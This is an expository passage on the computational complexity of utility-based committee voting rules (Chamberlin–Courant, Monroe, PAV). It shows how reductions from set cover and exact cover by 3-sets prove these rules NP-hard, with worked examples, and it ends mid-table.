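# Proving utility-based voting rules hard to compute: reductions from set cover and exact cover

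## Committees, utilities and what it means for a rule to be hard to compute

A multi-winner voting rule takes the preferences of a group of voters and returns a fixed number of winners, called the committee. Parliaments and boards of trustees are the standard examples, but the same mathematics covers choosing the films an airline loads onto its planes or the journals a library subscribes to. In many of these rules, each voter assigns each candidate a number, called a utility. A formula uses these numbers to score every possible committee, and the committee with the highest score wins. For some formulas, a computer can find the winning committee quickly. For most of the others, researchers in computational social choice have proved the task NP-hard, which means that no method can be both exact and fast on every election unless P = NP, which few experts believe. Their proofs usually rewrite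 a covering problem, which asks whether a few sets together contain everything, as an election.

### Voters, candidates and utilities

An election has a set $N$ of $n$ voters, a set $C$ of $m$ candidates and a committee size $k$. The utility profile is a table of numbers $u_i(c) \ge 0$, one for each voter $i$ and candidate $c$.

Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang (2014), in *Finding a Collective Set of Items*, allow any non-negative numbers in the utility table, so one voter may have large, varied utilities while another has utilities near zero. Real ballots usually give less information. An approval ballot only separates the candidates a voter likes (utility 1) from the rest (utility 0). A ranked ballot gives an order, which is usually converted into numbers with the Borda score. The candidate in position $p$ of a ranking of $m$ candidates gets utility $m - p$, so with six candidates the top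 choice is worth 5 and the last is worth 0. Approval and Borda profiles are both special cases of arbitrary non-negative utilities, but neither contains the other, which will matter for what a hardness proof establishes.

### Four rules

Top-k by total utility adds up everything. A committee $W$ scores

$$\sum_{i \in N} \sum_{c \in W} u_i(c).$$

With approval ballots this rule elects the $k$ candidates with the most approvals.

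The Chamberlin–Courant rule, from 1983, counts only the best committee member for each voter:

$$\sum_{i \in N} \max_{c \in W} u_i(c).$$

Each voter is represented by one committee member and gets no utility from the others. Since one member may represent many more voters than another, Chamberlin and Courant proposed giving each member a vote in the assembly proportional to the number of voters they represent.

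Burt Monroe's rule of 1995 puts the balance into the election itself. It needs an assignment $f$ of voters to committee members in which the members have roughly equal shares. Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar (2008), in *On the complexity of achieving proportional representation*, make this precise by requiring at least $\lfloor n/k \rfloor$ voters (that is, $n/k$ rounded down) for every member. The score is the best total that a balanced assignment can reach:

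$$\max_{f \text{ balanced}} \; \sum_{i \in N} u_i(f(i)).$$

Monroe's balance requirement can lower a committee's score. If five voters approve only $a$, two approve only $c$, and $k = 2$, then $\{a,c\}$ gets the full score of 7 under Chamberlin–Courant. Under Monroe's rule, $c$ must represent at least three voters, one of whom approves only $a$, so the score is 6.

Thiele rules, which the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed in the late 19th century, use approval ballots. A voter who approves $j$ members of the committee adds $w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_j$ to its score, where the weights never increase. Proportional approval voting (PAV) has the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Weights that are all 1 give top-k again, and the weights 1, 0, 0, … give Chamberlin–Courant on approval ballots, so PAV lies between the two. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2022)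 also counts rules with increasing weights as Thiele rules, but the main hardness theorem concerns weights that never increase. Skowron and colleagues extend the idea to arbitrary utilities by sorting a voter's utilities for the committee members from highest to lowest, multiplying the highest by $w_1$, the next by $w_2$ and so on, and adding the results.

*Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2015) gives a small profile on which the rules disagree. Seven voters elect two of the candidates $a, b, c, d$. Three voters approve $\{a,b\}$, two approve $\{c\}$ and two approve $\{d\}$. Of the six possible committees, four have identical scores by symmetry.

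| Committee | Total utility | Chamberlin–Courant | Monroe | PAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b} | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| {a,c}, {a,d}, {b,c} or {b,d} | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| {c,d} | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Top-k elects $\{a,b\}$, the two candidates with three approvals each, and leaves four of the seven voters without a representative. The other rules elect $\{a,c\}$ (after an alphabetical tie-break), which gives five voters a representative. The PAV score of $\{a,b\}$ is 4.5 because each of the three satisfied voters contributes 1 + 1/2. Monroe's requirement does not reduce the number of represented voters here, because the third voter that $c$ must take on can be an approver of $d$, who would have no representative anyway.

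Chamberlin–Courant and PAV agree on this profile but can differ on others. Lackner and Skowron give an election with twelve voters and four seats in which Chamberlin–Courant selects the only committee that gives every voter an approved member, although two of its members have just one supporter each. PAV selects a committee that leaves two voters with no approved member but gives seven others at least two.

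The rules can also choose different committees when ballots are ranked. In an example from Skowron and colleagues, six voters rank six candidates, labeled here $x_1$ to $x_6$, and elect three. The Borda utilities are as follows.

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 3 voters | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Each of 2 voters | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 voter | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
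| Total | 23 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Top-k selects $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$. Chamberlin–Courant selects $\{x_1, x_5, x_6\}$ because it contains every voter's first choice and so reaches the maximum score of 30. With the weights 2, 1, 0, which count each voter's best committee member twice and the second-best once, the winner is $\{x_1, x_2, x_6\}$ with a score of 77.

### Why top-k is easy and the other rules are not

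The formula for top-k has two sums, and one may swap them:

$$\sum_{c \in W} \Big( \sum_{i \in N} u_i(c) \Big).$$

The inner sum depends only on $c$. A computer can calculate this total for each candidate, sort the candidates from highest to lowest and take the first $k$. Replacing a committee member with a candidate who has a higher total always raises the score, so no other committee can do better. In the seven-voter election the totals are 3, 3, 2 and 2. The method needs about $n \times m$ additions and a sort, whatever the utilities are.

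This works because a committee's score is the sum of its candidates' separate scores. Satisfaction approval voting, which Aziz and colleagues also study, has the same property, so it is as easy to compute as top-k. It splits each voter's single point equally among the candidates the voter approves. Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour designed it to represent more diverse interests. In the example, $a$ and $b$ get 1.5 points each and $c$ and $d$ get 2 each, so the rule elects $\{c,d\}$.

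Under Chamberlin–Courant there is no such number for each candidate, because a candidate's contribution depends on who else is on the committee. In the seven-voter election, adding $b$ to a committee that contains only $c$ raises the score by 3. Adding $b$ to a committee that contains only $a$ does not raise the score, because $a$ already represents the same three voters. Under PAV the two gains are 3 and 1.5. Neither rule therefore gives each candidate a fixed value to sort by.

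An obvious repair, though it does not always work, is to build the committee one member at a time, each time adding the candidate who raises the score most. On the seven voters this works for PAV. The method adds $a$, the weight of the three $a$-voters drops to one half, and it then adds $c$. Lackner and Skowron give a profile of 23 voters with $k = 2$ where it fails, in which three voters approve $\{a,b\}$, six $\{a,d\}$, four $\{b\}$, five $\{c\}$ and five $\{c,d\}$. The method first adds $d$, which has the most approvals, 11. The best addition is then $c$, worth 7.5, for a total of 18.5. But $\{a,c\}$, whose members share no voters, scores 19, and the method cannot reach it after adding $d$.

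Trying every committee always gives the correct answer, but there can be too many to try. With 100 candidates there are 161,700 committees of three, about 17 trillion committees of ten, and about $10^{29}$ committees of fifty. Procaccia and colleagues point out that the number is at most $m^k$, which is manageable as long as $k$ stays small and fixed. They show that trying every committee is also manageable for such $k$ under Monroe's rule, where scoring a single committee requires finding the best balanced assignment, which they do with a standard method for transportation problems. The hardness results are therefore about elections in which $k$ can grow with the number of candidates.

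None of this proves that Chamberlin–Courant or PAV is hard. Two naive methods fail, and there could be a clever one.

### From "who wins?" to a yes-or-no question

Complexity theory is simplest for yes-or-no questions, so the standard approach is to replace "who wins?" with a threshold question: given a utility profile, a committee size $k$ and a number $t$, is there a committee of size $k$ with a score of at least $t$? For the seven voters under PAV, the answer is yes for $t = 5$ and no for $t = 5.5$. Ties cause no difficulty because the answer doesn't depend on how many committees share the top score.

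A fast method for finding the winner would also answer the threshold question. We could run it, compute the score of the committee it returns, and compare that score with $t$. If the score is below $t$, the answer is no, because no other committee scores higher than the winner. So if the threshold question has no fast method, neither does finding the winner, and the hardness proofs need no other link between the two questions.

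Answers to threshold questions can also be used to find a winning committee, so the threshold question is not just an artificial substitute. For example, under Chamberlin–Courant with approval ballots, the best score is a whole number between 0 and $n$, so we can find it by repeatedly halving the range, with about $\log_2 n$ threshold questions. We then go through the candidates in turn, removing each one and asking whether those who remain still contain a committee with the best score. If they don't, we put the candidate back. After at most $m$ further questions, exactly $k$ candidates remain, and they form a winning committee.

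A yes-answer to the threshold question is also quick to check. Suppose somebody claims that a PAV score of 5 is possible for the seven voters and offers $\{a,c\}$ as evidence. One goes through the voters, counts how many members of $\{a,c\}$ each approves, and adds up the weights. For Monroe's rule the evidence should include the assignment of voters to members, and one also checks that the assignment is balanced. Nothing comparable is at hand for a no-answer. To show that 5.5 is out of reach, one goes through all six committees or thinks of an argument. (Checking that a committee reaches a given score is also much less than checking that it wins, which is a claim about all its rivals.)

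### P, NP and the direction of a reduction

The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some method answers in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Throughout the literature, "fast" means polynomial in this sense. This is a generous standard, but it excludes exponential growth, which is much worse. Procaccia and colleagues point out that a method that takes $2^n$ steps needs more than $10^{100}$ of them at $n = 400$, many more than there are particles in the known universe.

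The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose yes-answers have evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. The threshold questions for all four rules are in NP, by the argument just given. Every question in P is also in NP, since a polynomial-time method for answering the question can confirm a yes-answer without any evidence. Whether NP contains any questions outside P is the P versus NP problem.

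A reduction compares the difficulty of two problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same yes-or-no answer. The translation has to be fast because a slow one could solve the instance of A and then write down a trivial instance of B with the right answer. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

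A single reduction from any of the thousands of known NP-complete problems is enough to prove a new problem NP-hard. Every problem in NP reduces to the known problem, and chaining two reductions gives another reduction, so every problem in NP also reduces to the new one.

To prove a voting rule hard to compute, one translates a known hard problem into an election, not the other way round. Anyone with a fast program for the voting rule could then solve the hard problem by translating it, running the program and reading off the answer. So if the hard problem has no fast method, neither does the voting rule.

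Translating a voting rule into a hard problem does not show that the rule is hard to compute. In 1998 Richard Potthoff and Steven Brams wrote the Monroe and Chamberlin–Courant rules as integer programs, which are optimization problems over whole numbers. Integer programming is NP-complete in general, but top-k, which is easy to compute, can also be written as an integer program. Their translation gave a way to compute winners with existing software, and evidence that the two rules are no harder than integer programming. Proving that the rules are hard required a translation in the other direction, from a known hard problem into elections.

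The scope of a hardness proof also depends on which elections the translation produces. If it produces only approval profiles, the rule is hard for approval ballots and so also for arbitrary utilities, because a method for arbitrary utilities would have to handle zeros and ones. A proof that uses elaborate utilities leaves open whether the rule is easy for approval ballots, and a proof for approval ballots does not show whether it is hard for Borda utilities. There are therefore separate theorems for what looks like the same rule.

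### Where P versus NP stands

These NP-hardness results rule out polynomial-time methods only if P ≠ NP. If P = NP, every threshold question above has such a method.

Whether P equals NP is still an open question as of early December 2026, as Konstantin Kakaes confirmed on 3 December in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. The nearest thing to progress so far came in late November, when Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs, within hours of each other, that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, complexity theorists had regarded that conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Nobody yet knows whether the new proofs help with P versus NP itself. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who has written a book on the problem, still believes that P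 ≠ NP, but in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) he sees no good approach to a proof and does not expect one in his lifetime.

In October OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis holds that, for some fixed $c > 0$, any method for 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new method's running time is $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$ times a polynomial, which is below every $2^{cn}$ for large $n$ but far above any polynomial. Lower bounds on running time that relied on the hypothesis, including any for voting rules, are no longer supported. NP-hardness proofs need only P ≠ NP and are unaffected. The new method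 does not speed up anything in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

Fortnow also notes that P could equal NP through a method too slow to use, and that P could differ from NP while existing solvers work well on the problems people care about. Unless P equals NP, an NP-hard voting rule has no method that is exact and fast on *all* elections, including the strange ones that reductions produce.

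### How the results accumulated

The first such theorems concerned older rules that were not designed for committees. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that finding the winners is NP-hard under the methods of Charles Dodgson (better known as Lewis Carroll) and John Kemeny, and they treated this as a serious objection to adopting a rule. In 2008 Procaccia and colleagues proved that the threshold questions for the committee rules Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe are NP-complete even with approval ballots. When utilities can be any numbers, Chamberlin–Courant is close to the k-median problem, in which one places $k$ facilities to minimize customers' total distance to the nearest one. That problem had been known to be NP-hard since 1979, so the new parts were the restriction to utilities of zero and one and the extension to Monroe's rule. Tyler Lu and Craig Boutilier added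 Borda utilities for Chamberlin–Courant in 2011, in work on recommending a small set of options to a large group.

Proving PAV hard took longer. Aziz and colleagues credit the rule to Forest Simmons in 2001, while Lackner and Skowron trace it to Thiele's original paper. A 2010 survey by Kilgour described it only as computationally demanding. Aziz and colleagues proved it NP-hard in 2015, even when each voter approves just two candidates. Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang had independently reached a similar but much more general result in a 2014 preprint, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. They showed that every family of weights that never rise and are not all equal gives an NP-hard rule, even with approval ballots. Top-k has equal weights, and they conjecture that it is the only natural easy case. Changing just one of its weights from 1 to 0, so that each voter counts every committee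 member except the one he or she likes least, already makes the rule NP-hard.

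## Turning a covering problem into an election

Most of these hardness proofs start from the problem of choosing a few subsets from a given list so that together they contain every element of a ground set. The general version of this problem is called set cover. *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* (Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2013) defines an instance as a ground set $U$, a family of subsets of $U$ and a number $K$. The answer is yes if $K$ or fewer of the subsets have $U$ as their union.

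Exact cover by 3-sets, or X3C, is a more regular version of set cover. The ground set has $3q$ elements, every subset in the list has three elements, and one has to pick $q$ subsets that cover the ground set. Since $q$ subsets of three elements can cover all $3q$ elements only if no two of them overlap, every cover of this size is exact, meaning that each element lies in exactly one chosen subset.

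Set cover and exact cover are among the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. For the NP-completeness of exact cover by 3-sets (X3C), voting papers usually cite Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 handbook.

### Two small instances

Example A has six elements, so $q = 2$, and four subsets: $S_1 = \{1,2,3\}$, $S_2 = \{4,5,6\}$, $S_3 = \{1,4,5\}$ and $S_4 = \{2,4,6\}$. Example B is the same except that $S_2 = \{3,4,5\}$. In the table, a 1 means that the element in that row belongs to the subset in that column.

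| Element | S1 | S2 in Example A | S2 in Example B | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In Example A, only $S_1$ contains element 3, so any cover must include it. That leaves 4, 5 and 6, the elements of $S_2$, so $S_1$ and $S_2$ form the only exact cover. In Example B, only $S_4$ contains element 6. Choosing it leaves 1, 3 and 5, and no subset consists of those three, so there is no exact cover.

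These instances are easy because one element forces the first choice. In a large instance most elements can lie in several subsets, and a wrong choice may show up only much later.

### The translation

We can read the table of zeros and ones as an approval profile, with each row a voter and each column a candidate. In Example A, voter 3 then approves only $c_1$, and voter 4 approves $c_2$, $c_3$ and $c_4$. Procaccia and colleagues use this reading in their proof to build an election from an X3C instance with $3q$ elements and $m$ subsets, as follows.

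- There is one voter for each element and one candidate $c_j$ for each subset $S_j$.
- Voter $i$ approves $c_j$ exactly when element $i$ belongs to $S_j$.
- The committee size is $k = q$.
- The threshold question is whether some committee of that size gives every voter a representative he or she approves, which means a score of $3q$.

The paper states this with misrepresentation instead of utility. Each voter adds 1 to the total if they don't approve of their representative and 0 otherwise, and the goal is a total of 0. With $3q$ voters, this means a utility score of $3q$.

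Writing down the election takes about $3q \times m$ steps, so the translation is fast. It needs no dummy candidates or voters.

### Both directions of the proof

It remains to show that the X3C instance and the election always have the same answer. This takes one argument for each direction, and each must work for both Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe.

Suppose the X3C instance has an exact cover $S_{j_1}, \dots, S_{j_q}$, and take the committee $\{c_{j_1}, \dots, c_{j_q}\}$. Each element $i$ lies in exactly one of the chosen subsets, so we can assign voter $i$ to the corresponding candidate, whom voter $i$ approves. Every voter contributes 1, so the score is $3q$, which is all we need for Chamberlin–Courant. Monroe also requires a balanced assignment, in which every member represents at least $\lfloor 3q/q \rfloor = 3$ voters. This assignment is balanced because the chosen subsets are disjoint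 and have three elements each, so each member represents exactly three voters.

Suppose that some committee of $q$ candidates has a score of at least $3q$. There are $3q$ voters and each contributes at most 1, so every voter must have an approved representative. Each element therefore lies in at least one of the $q$ corresponding subsets. By the counting argument above, $q$ subsets of size three can cover all $3q$ elements only if they do not overlap, so they form an exact cover. The same reasoning works for Monroe's rule, because a balanced assignment with a score of $3q$ also gives every voter an approved representative.

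So the two questions always have the same answer. The previous section showed that the threshold questions are in NP, so both are NP-complete.

Here are the scores of all six possible committees in the two examples.

| Committee | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| {c1,c2} | 6 | 5 |
| {c1,c3} | 5 | 5 |
| {c1,c4} | 5 | 5 |
| {c2,c3} | 4 | 4 |
| {c2,c4} | 4 | 5 |
| {c3,c4} | 5 | 5 |

In Example A, a program for Chamberlin–Courant would return $\{c_1, c_2\}$, which represents all six voters and so gives us the exact cover. In Example B, it would return one of the five committees that tie at 5. Any of them would show that there is no exact cover, because 5 is below 6.

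Each committee's score is the same under Monroe's rule, whether or not the committee comes from an exact cover. Only three voters approve each candidate, so if we assign every voter who can have an approved representative to one, no member receives more than three voters. The remaining voters fill the free places, and every member ends up with exactly three. For example, $\{c_1, c_3\}$ in Example A represents voters 1, 2 and 3 through $c_1$ and voters 4 and 5 through $c_3$. Voter 6, who approves neither, goes to $c_3$. The definition of balance doesn't matter either. Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2014), in *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation*, also limit a member's share to at most $n/k$ rounded up, but here $n/k$ is exactly 3, so the two limits coincide.

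Top-k solves neither puzzle. Every candidate has three approvals, so every pair has a total utility of 6 and all six committees tie. Adding members one at a time works in Example A if an alphabetical tie-break puts $c_1$ first, because $c_2$ then adds three voters. If the tie-break picks $c_3$ first, the best next candidate adds only two voters, so the committee covers 5.

### What the theorem covers

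The theorem applies to approval ballots, and so also to arbitrary non-negative utilities. It holds even if exactly three voters approve each candidate. The proof constructs elections with only three voters per seat. No parliament has so few, but a method that is exact and fast on all elections would have to handle these too.

The proof also shows that even deciding whether a committee of size $k$ can represent every voter is hard. Betzler and colleagues point out that the same elections therefore prove hardness for versions of the two rules that judge a committee by its worst-off voter instead of the total. With approval ballots, the worst-off voter has utility 1 exactly when every voter has an approved representative.

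With Borda utilities, the corresponding question is whether every voter can be represented by their first choice. Under Chamberlin–Courant, this is possible exactly when at most $k$ different candidates are ranked first. A hardness proof for ranked ballots must therefore use thresholds at which some voters get less than their first choice.

The number three can't be lowered to two, because the problem can be solved in polynomial time when at most two voters approve each candidate. We can draw the voters as points and each candidate with two approvals as a line between two of them. A standard method then finds a maximum matching, the largest set of lines in which no two share a point. If it has at least $k$ lines, any $k$ of them represent $2k$ voters, and no committee can do better. If it has fewer, we take all of them and fill the remaining seats with candidates who each represent one more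 voter, for as long as there are any.

The same translation can prove other objectives hard after small changes. *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (2025) considers an objective that counts the pairs of voters who approve a common committee member. Its proof uses two voters for each element, because with only one, a committee whose members overlap can score as high as an exact cover. In Example A with one voter per element, $\{c_1, c_2\}$ connects six pairs of voters, three through each member. But $\{c_1, c_3\}$ also connects six, because the two candidates share only voter 1 and one voter doesn't make a pair. With two voters per element, six voters approve each candidate, which gives 15 pairs per candidate, and the threshold is $15q$. The committee $\{c_1, c_2\}$ then connects 30 pairs, but $\{c_1, c_3\}$ connects only 29, since both members connect the two voters for element 1. Any overlap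 loses at least one pair, so only an exact cover reaches the threshold.

### Maximum coverage under another name

In the covering problems so far, the chosen subsets must contain every element. In maximum coverage, the goal is to choose $K$ subsets that together contain as many elements as possible. The yes-or-no version adds a target $T$, and the answer is yes if some $K$ subsets together contain at least $T$ elements. Set cover is the special case in which $T$ is the total number of elements.

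A covering problem becomes an election under the Chamberlin–Courant rule with approval ballots. In the correspondence given by Skowron and Faliszewski (2013) in *Approximating the MaxCover Problem with Bounded Frequencies in FPT Time*, each element becomes a voter, each set becomes a candidate approved by the voters in it, and the number of sets one may pick becomes the committee size. A committee's score is the number of elements it covers, and its misrepresentation is the number it leaves uncovered. Maximizing score and minimizing misrepresentation give the same winners, so the choice between them matters only when approximating the optimum.

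The identity is stronger than the reduction from X3C, which produces only a small subset of approval elections. Every approval election is an instance of maximum coverage and vice versa, so hardness results and algorithms carry over in both directions. According to Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Dorit Hochbaum and Anu Pathria proved the yes-or-no version of maximum coverage NP-complete in 1998 by a reduction from set cover. Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022), in *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules*, note that the hardness of maximum coverage directly implies that of approval Chamberlin–Courant. The Chamberlin–Courant half of the 2008 theorem therefore already followed from the 1998 result. The Monroe half did not, because maximum coverage has no counterpart to equal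 shares.

Lindeboom and colleagues apply the identity to online deliberation platforms such as Polis, where participants vote on one another's statements. Picking a few statements so that as many participants as possible agree with at least one is a maximum coverage problem. It is also a Chamberlin–Courant election with the statements as candidates.

Researchers can also start a new hardness proof from the voting rule itself instead of a covering problem. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) reduces approval Chamberlin–Courant to an objective about representing groups of voters.

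### The remark on the k-median problem

Procaccia and colleagues remark that the k-median problem of placing facilities near customers is the Chamberlin–Courant rule if the possible sites are candidates, the customers are voters and the distances are misrepresentation values. Oded Kariv and Louis Hakimi's 1979 proof that k-median is hard therefore already covered the rule with arbitrary misrepresentation values. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko observe that Monroe's rule corresponds to the version in which each facility can serve only the same limited number of customers.

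The older result doesn't imply the one for approval ballots, because it leaves open whether the problem becomes easy when every distance is 0 or 1. Points on a map can't always have such distances. In Example A, voter 2 would be at distance 0 from $c_1$, $c_1$ at distance 0 from voter 1, and voter 1 at distance 0 from $c_3$. Voter 2 and $c_3$ would then have to be in the same place, but their distance is 1.

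We can fix this by setting the distance to 1 for an approved candidate and 3 for any other. A detour from a voter to a candidate through other voters and candidates has at least three legs of length at least 1, so it is at least as long as the direct route. The total distance is then $n$ plus twice the number of unrepresented voters, so the winners stay the same. In Example A, $\{c_1, c_2\}$ has a total distance of 6 and every other pair has at least 8. The 2008 proof therefore also shows that k-median is hard, even when the distances take only two values and obey the triangle inequality.

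Megiddo and Supowit (1984), in *On the Complexity of Some Common Geometric Location Problems*, proved k-median NP-hard for customers in the plane, both for straight-line distance and for distance along a rectangular street grid. This suggests that the rule remains hard to compute when voters' opinions are points in a plane. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it lets facilities go anywhere, whereas an election has a fixed list of candidates.

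### Choosing the covering problem

For Chamberlin–Courant, a reduction from set cover works as well as one from X3C. The translation is the same, with $k = K$ and a threshold of $n$. The only difference is that a cover may use fewer than $K$ subsets, while a committee has exactly $k$ members. Adding a member never lowers a Chamberlin–Courant score, so any remaining candidates can fill the free seats.

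The reduction from set cover fails under Monroe's rule for two reasons. First, an extra member can lower the score. If all six voters approve only $a$, the committee $\{a\}$ scores 6, but a second member must represent three of the voters, which lowers the score to 3. Second, covers can be unbalanced. With seven elements and $K = 2$, the subsets $\{1,2,3,4,5\}$ and $\{6,7\}$ form a cover. They produce the election from the previous section in which five voters approve only $a$ and two approve only $c$. Its Monroe score is 6 out of 7, so the reduction would map a yes-instance to a no-instance. X3C avoids both problems because it fixes the number of subsets in a cover and the size of each.

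Hitting set is set cover with the roles of sets and elements swapped. Given a family of sets, the task is to find $k$ elements that include at least one from each set. In the election, each row of the table gives a ballot, which is a set of candidates, and the committee must contain at least one candidate from every ballot. In Example A the ballots are $\{c_1,c_3\}$, $\{c_1,c_4\}$, $\{c_1\}$, $\{c_2,c_3,c_4\}$, $\{c_2,c_3\}$ and $\{c_2,c_4\}$, and $\{c_1,c_2\}$ hits all six.

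Betzler and colleagues use hitting set to study small committees. Trying every committee of $k$ out of $m$ candidates takes about $m^k$ steps. In a better method, $k$ would affect only a separate factor, as in $2^k$ times a polynomial. They show that Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe have such a method only if hitting set does, which most researchers consider unlikely.

X3C can't support this kind of result. Its elections have $3k$ voters, so a small committee means few voters, and Betzler and colleagues give a method that is fast when there are few voters, no matter how many candidates there are. The regularity that makes the Monroe proof work also limits it to elections in which the number of seats grows in proportion to the number of voters.

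Vertex cover restricts the rows of the table instead of the columns. Given a graph, the task is to find $K$ vertices that touch every edge. The edges are the elements and each vertex is the set of edges that touch it, so every element lies in exactly two sets and every voter approves exactly two candidates. For example, if three voters approve $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,c\}$, no single candidate represents all of them, but any two do. Chamberlin–Courant is therefore hard even when each ballot has only two names. It is easy when each ballot has one name, because electing the candidates with the most approvals is optimal. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko base their Chamberlin–Courant proofs on vertex cover and their Monroe proofs on X3C, because vertex cover does not force the candidates to represent equal numbers of voters.

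Vertex cover also shows how much the threshold can matter. Suppose every voter approves two candidates and we ask whether $k$ members can represent everybody. For small $k$, we can pick a voter without a representative, try adding each of his or her two candidates, and repeat until the seats run out. One of the two must be on the committee, so there are at most $2^k$ cases to check. If only $t$ of the voters need to be represented, this method fails, because the voter we picked may be one of those left out. Skowron and Faliszewski report that the version with a target $t$ is hard for small $k$ in a similar sense to hitting set, although the version that requires full coverage is not.

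Restricted X3C has $3h$ elements and $3h$ subsets of three elements each, and every element lies in exactly three of the subsets. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (2025) credits Teofilo Gonzalez with proving in 1985 that this version is still NP-complete. Example A becomes a restricted instance if we add the subsets $\{1,3,6\}$ and $\{2,3,5\}$, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ still form its only exact cover.

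Procaccia and colleagues' proof works unchanged if it starts from restricted X3C, and it then gives a stronger theorem. Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe are hard even when every voter approves exactly three candidates and exactly three voters approve each candidate. Such short ballots are realistic, and Skowron and Faliszewski give the example of Polish parliamentary elections, in which voters could list up to three candidates.

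In *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026) use both versions to study how many approvals have to change before the result of an election does. For Chamberlin–Courant, PAV and every other Thiele rule whose second weight is lower than its first, they reduce from X3C. For the rules that add one member at a time, they reduce from restricted X3C, because these proofs track the candidates' scores from round to round and a fully regular instance keeps the arithmetic manageable.

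| Source problem | What is regular | What the prover gets from it | Results it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set cover | Nothing | A direct translation, with the committee size equal to the number of sets | Chamberlin–Courant with approval ballots |
| Hitting set | Nothing | The same table read by rows, so that ballots are the sets | Hardness for small committees |
| Vertex cover | Each element is in two sets | Ballots with two approvals | Chamberlin–Courant with very short ballots |
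| X3C | Each set has three elements, and a cover has q sets | Covers without overlap and equal shares of three voters | Monroe, PAV and other Thiele rules |
| Restricted X3C | As X3C, and each element is in three sets | Ballots with three approvals as well | Short ballots, and rules that add one member at a time |
| Maximum coverage | Nothing | A target below full coverage | Limits on near-optimal committees |

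General set cover is also unsuitable for PAV. Under PAV, a committee gains extra score from voters who approve two of its members, so overlapping sets can outscore a cover.

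## Adapting the proof to rules that reward several approved candidates

Suppose six voters, numbered to match the elements 1 to 6, elect a two-seat committee from three candidates: $a$ for the set $\{1,2,3,4,5\}$, $b$ for $\{1,2,3,4\}$ and $c$ for $\{6\}$. The only committee that covers all six elements is $\{a,c\}$. It gives every voter one approved member, so its PAV score is 6. But $\{a,b\}$ scores 7, because voters 1 to 4 approve both members and contribute 1.5 each, and voter 5 contributes 1. PAV therefore elects $\{a,b\}$, which has no member that voter 6 approves.

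Choosing a different threshold doesn't help. If $c$ stands for $\{5\}$ instead, there is no cover, but $\{a,b\}$ still wins with a score of 7. The yes-instance and the no-instance therefore produce elections with the same best score.

The plain translation from set cover fails for PAV, whose second weight is 1/2, and for every other Thiele rule with a positive second weight, that is, for all except Chamberlin–Courant. Let $w_1 = 1$, and take the sets $\{1,\dots,s+1\}$, $\{1,\dots,s\}$ and $\{s+2\}$. The first and third sets form a cover and score $s+2$. The first two overlap and score $s + 1 + s\,w_2$, which is higher when $s > 1/w_2$.

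### Counting approvals instead of voters

The proof for Chamberlin–Courant bounded the score using the fact that no voter contributes more than 1. Under PAV a voter can contribute more, but in an X3C election we can instead bound the score using the number of approvals each candidate receives. Exactly three voters approve each candidate, so every committee of $q$ members receives $3q$ approvals in total.

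Let $a_i$ be the number of committee members that voter $i$ approves, and scale the weights so that $w_1 = 1$, which doesn't change the winners. Since no weight is larger than 1,

$$\sum_{i} (w_1 + \dots + w_{a_i}) \;\le\; \sum_{i} a_i \;=\; 3q.$$

If $w_2 < 1$, a voter's contribution equals $a_i$ only when $a_i$ is 0 or 1. A score of $3q$ therefore means that no voter approves two members. Since there are $3q$ approvals and $3q$ voters, each voter approves exactly one member, so the committee is an exact cover. Conversely, an exact cover gives every voter one approved member and scores $3q$. So the election from the previous section, with the same committee size $k = q$ and threshold $3q$, also proves hardness for PAV and every other Thiele rule with $w_1 > w_2$. Faliszewski and colleagues call these rules unit-decreasing.

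With two seats, the PAV score is 6 minus 1/2 for each voter who approves both members.

| Committee | Voters approving both, Example A | PAV score, Example A | Voters approving both, Example B | PAV score, Example B |
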